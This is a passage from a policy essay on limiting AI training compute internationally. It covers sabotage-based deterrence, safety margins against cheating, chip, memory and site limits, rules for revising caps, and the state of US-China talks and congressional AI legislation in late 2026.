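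Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a similar threat could restrain rivals without a treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage it, first by secretly interfering with its training runs and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from making the bid. To strengthen the arrangement, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

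The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that a government may not know when to act. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it and can retaliate afterwards, but it has to sabotage a training run before the run succeeds, when the evidence may be little more than a busy data centre. It may miss the run, or act out of nervousness and attack a site that is serving customers. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs monitoring about as much as a cap does. Sabotage may also only delay a run, because the owner can restart from a saved copy of the weights.

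### Setting the limit below the danger level

Experts who expect some cheating can recommend a lower cap to allow for it. Suppose a training run of M FLOP would be dangerous, and developers exceed any cap by 44%, the overrun that Gagern and colleagues gave for bluefin tuna in 2005–2011. A cap of L then leads to runs of 1.44L, so L must be no higher than M/1.44, or about 0.69M. If M is 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap should be at most about 6.9×10²⁴ FLOP. The tuna figure only illustrates the method, since nobody knows the right percentage for AI.

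The same calculation can allow for governments setting a cap above the one experts recommend. If governments adopt a cap 20% above the recommendation and developers exceed that cap by 44%, experts would have to recommend M/(1.2 × 1.44), or 0.58M. But governments that know about the allowance may treat M as the real limit and add more than 20% to the recommendation.

Developers can also cancel out the margin by cheating more. Suppose they want runs of 1.44M and will cheat as much as they need to. Lowering the cap from M to M/1.44 would leave their runs at 1.44M and raise the measured overrun from 44% to 107%. A margin works only if the people it limits respond to the lower cap, as the bluefin fleets partly did when governments cut their quotas.

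A more serious problem for AI is that 44% is an average. If nine of ten developers train exactly at the cap and the tenth uses 5.4 times as much compute, the average overrun is 44%. With the cap at M/1.44, the tenth developer's run is 3.75 times the danger level, M. Since a single dangerous model may be enough for disaster, the margin has to cover the worst breach rather than the average. No realistic margin covers a developer who ignores the cap.

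Better training methods also use up the margin. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, M falls by a factor of 1.44 in about four months. If they cut it tenfold each year, the same fall takes less than two months. Experts' proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, so they cannot locate M to within 44%. A small margin is most useful for honest errors, such as a failed run that a company forgot to count.

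### Limiting things that inspectors can count

A training run leaves little physical trace once it ends, but the chips remain, so an inspector who arrives a month late can still find more chips than are allowed. Port inspectors could check a tanker's equipment more easily than its discharges for much the same reason.

A compute cap can be converted into a chip limit. An H100 running for a year at the useful speed assumed earlier performs about 1.3×10²² FLOP, so anyone with fewer than about 790 of them would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is 79 chips for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 79,000 for a cap of 10²⁷. If inspectors expected to take two years to find an unregistered site, they would have to halve these limits.

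A chip limit has the drawback of restricting uses other than training. A hospital with 1,000 H100s would have to register them or move its work to a monitored site, even if it never trained a model. The limit also needs updating as chips get faster. Setting it in H100-equivalents avoids this, but requires an agreed way of rating each new chip design.

A developer can get by with less speed more easily than with less memory, because a model has to fit in some kind of memory while it trains. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per weight, so the 1,280 gigabytes at which MIRI would require registration could hold a model of about 80 billion weights. A developer could put part of a larger model in slower, ordinary memory, but training would take longer and give searchers more time to find it.

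A limit on sites would allow large training runs only at licensed data centres. With 20 licensed sites, 200 inspectors could keep ten at each. This would help them check declared training and would make any other large cluster suspicious, but someone would still have to look for undeclared sites. Governments would also have to choose which companies got licences, which would give those companies an advantage over the rest.

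### Keeping the limit up to date

A fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve, so a treaty also needs a rule for changing the cap. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that could test models trained under the cap to see whether the limits need revising. They call their numbers guesses and suggest that a real treaty might leave such details out of the main text, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements. Governments could then change a number without renegotiating the whole treaty, but either country could still veto a lasting reduction.

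Governments could instead let expert advice take effect automatically. The mildest version would copy American fisheries law, under which the limit cannot exceed the advised level. A stronger version would adopt the advised cap unless both countries voted against it within, say, 60 days. Neither government could then keep an outdated cap in place by refusing to vote.

A formula would leave even less to negotiate. Governments could agree to set each year's cap by dividing the previous year's cap by the measured gain in efficiency. This would reduce politicians' influence over the cap but give them more reason to influence the people who measure the gain. A committee with equal numbers of American and Chinese experts might deadlock over whether the gain was threefold or fivefold, so the treaty would also need a rule for resolving deadlocks, such as using the midpoint of the two estimates.

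Automatic rules also give a dissatisfied government fewer ways to object without leaving the treaty. The treaty could limit how far the cap can fall in one year, which would make compliance easier but could leave the cap too high when training methods improve quickly.

Governments should revise the cap often enough that the margin lasts from one revision to the next. With a margin of 1.44 and a threefold yearly gain, that would mean every four months. Annual revision would need a margin of 3, or a cap that kept falling between reviews.

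Governments should also decide in advance what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the old cap stays in force, whoever wants a looser limit gains by stalling, and they gain even more if the cap lapses. If the cap instead falls automatically to a third of its value each year until governments agree otherwise, stalling tightens the limit, so those who want more compute have a reason to negotiate.

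Deducting an overrun from a company's later allowance, as the Atlantic tuna commission does with catches, would suit a limit on total compute better than a cap on each run. As in fishing, the regulator would have to deduct more for a hidden overrun than for an admitted one. But while catching fewer fish the next year helps a stock recover, the oversized model would still exist after the deduction. The regulator would also have to make the company delete the model or lock it away, and could not be sure that no copies remained.

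### Whether governments want a limit

All these designs assume that governments want a limit to work. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said that it does.

At their September 2026 meeting, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

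The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these accounts includes a commitment to restrict AI development.

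Trump's objections go beyond his wish to stay ahead of China. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September he said the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". He has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include foreign inspectors in American data centres, though he said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with the technology, according to VOA.

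Beijing has mostly objected to the motives behind the American proposals. After Amodei's September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Global Times* had some basis for suspecting Amodei's motives, because he had also called for tighter export controls on China (NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). In December, Chinese AI experts, who do not necessarily speak for the government, argued that innovation should continue alongside safety work (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

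An equal cap that came with access to chips might address some of China's objections. But Bessent has argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which would make it hard for Washington to offer that deal.

Congress could limit American companies without waiting for China. After the November elections, Democrats held at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and up to 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster.

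Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests he may have to reconsider that promise on AI because both parties support some regulation. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the election result made strong AI laws much more likely.

Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports. Lawmakers' ideas range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants an urgent pause. She was responding to Alexandr Wang's essay about losing control of superintelligence. Wang co-wrote the sabotage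 proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Those audits could later help enforce a compute cap, but her proposal, as the article describes it, does not include one.

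Tighter controls on chip exports have better prospects because both parties support them. Congress might add some to this year's defence bill. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) also predicts that lawmakers will question officials about how they stop buyers from reselling chips to restricted users. Stricter policing would make hidden clusters harder to build, but further restrictions on China could make it less willing to negotiate a cap.

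American voters have approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which many people dislike for their use of energy and water. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. These limits are simple to enforce because officials can easily see whether a company has built a data centre. But companies can build elsewhere, and a building ban doesn't stop them from using more of their existing chips for training.
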